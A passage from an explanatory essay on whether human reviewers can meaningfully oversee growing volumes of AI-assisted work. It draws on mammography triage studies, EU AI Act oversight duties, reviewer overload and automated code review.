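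Researchers can estimate that loss from old records, because radiologists have already read every image in them. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations. If radiologists had read only the high-risk ones, they would have done about 70% less reading and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening found. In a milder arrangement, AI replaces only the second reader for some women. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* modelled two versions of this. One cut the workload by 44% and missed one cancer that double reading found, while the other cut it by 37% and missed none.

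Once a programme stops reading low-risk mammograms, it can no longer make this comparison. A random sample would help less than in the software example, because 5,000 extra readings would find about one cancer. Sweden's cancer registry is a better check, because many missed cancers eventually cause symptoms and a doctor records the diagnosis. To get a similar check, a software team has to trace each failure to the change that caused it and record whether anyone had reviewed that change.

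### Oversight duties and overloaded reviewers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as Naito summarises it, requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems and be able to monitor how they operate and detect and correct anomalies. NIST, the US standards institute, asks organisations in a voluntary framework to define and document how people oversee AI. Naito argues that such provisions assume reviewers have the capacity to examine what they approve, however much there is.

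A company could appoint a qualified overseer, write down her procedure and then send her 400 cases in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. Whether she can detect anomalies at that speed depends on the cases. The American rules on Pap smears limit the pace directly by setting a maximum number of slides, although that maximum was once far too high. According to Naito's summary, Article 14 describes what overseers must be able to do but doesn't specify a number of cases or minutes. An inspector checking compliance would learn more from the number of cases reviewed per hour and the share of planted errors the overseer catches than from the written procedure.

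Naito goes further and argues that when the volume persistently exceeds reviewers' capacity, review becomes nominal, and people approve things they haven't really examined. He expects this where people remain accountable for errors, review capacity grows slowly and anyone can submit.

Overload can also make review look more successful. Suppose that 2% of 1,000 items are faulty and reviewers find 90% of the faults. They catch 18 and miss two. If the volume grows to 5,000 items and hurried reviewers find only half the faults, they catch 50 and miss 50. An organisation that sees only the caught faults would think its reviewers had become much more productive, even though the number of missed faults had grown 25-fold.

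Naito cites research on patent examiners that supports the idea that less time weakens review. When promotions reduced the hours examiners had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid on average. This result is hard to explain without the loss of time, since more experience might be expected to make examiners better at the job.

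However, review of an overloaded queue is not always nominal. Reviewers at the software company kept commenting on about as many pull requests as before, and in the invented example, a team that reviewed a tenth of the items found more than half of the faults. Overload makes complete review impossible, but reviewers can still do useful work if they choose the right items and say which ones they haven't checked.

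### Automating checks instead of slowing production

Slowing the machine leaves useful work undone, and this loss is easy to overlook because nobody sees it. Ronacher compares AI coding with the British textile industry. When weaving sped up, yarn became scarce, and manufacturers responded by spinning faster instead of slowing the looms. By the same reasoning, a machine should review machine-written code as severely as it can before a person sees it. Ronacher doubts that this solves the problem, because people remain accountable for the code and need to understand it, and he worries that they will end up rubber-stamping it.

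Naito objects that an AI checker can also be wrong, so someone has to check it. They can do that without repeating every decision it makes. The MASAI researchers tested an AI system's choices by following the women for two years, so they know roughly what effect the reduced reading had. Such evidence applies to a particular version in a particular setting. Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers can test later versions against the known outcomes. A software team could similarly keep a collection of past changes with known faults, run every new version of its automated reviewer on it, and add new faults as the team finds them.

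Greater accuracy also doesn't guarantee fewer failures. If 2% of 1,000 items contain an undetected fault, 20 faults get through. If better checks halve that rate while production grows to 5,000 items, 50 get through. For small software changes that a team can quickly undo, the extra output may be worth the extra faults. Naito argues that the absolute number of faults matters more when a single one can cause severe or irreversible harm, which is a reason to limit intake even after the automated checks improve.

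Naito's argument for limiting intake doesn't apply to work that tests can show is correct, and he excludes such work from his proposal. Many pull requests are only partly testable, since tests can show that a program gives the right answers but not that its design will be easy to change next year. A team could automatically reject changes that fail the tests and cap how many of the rest each reviewer gets per day.
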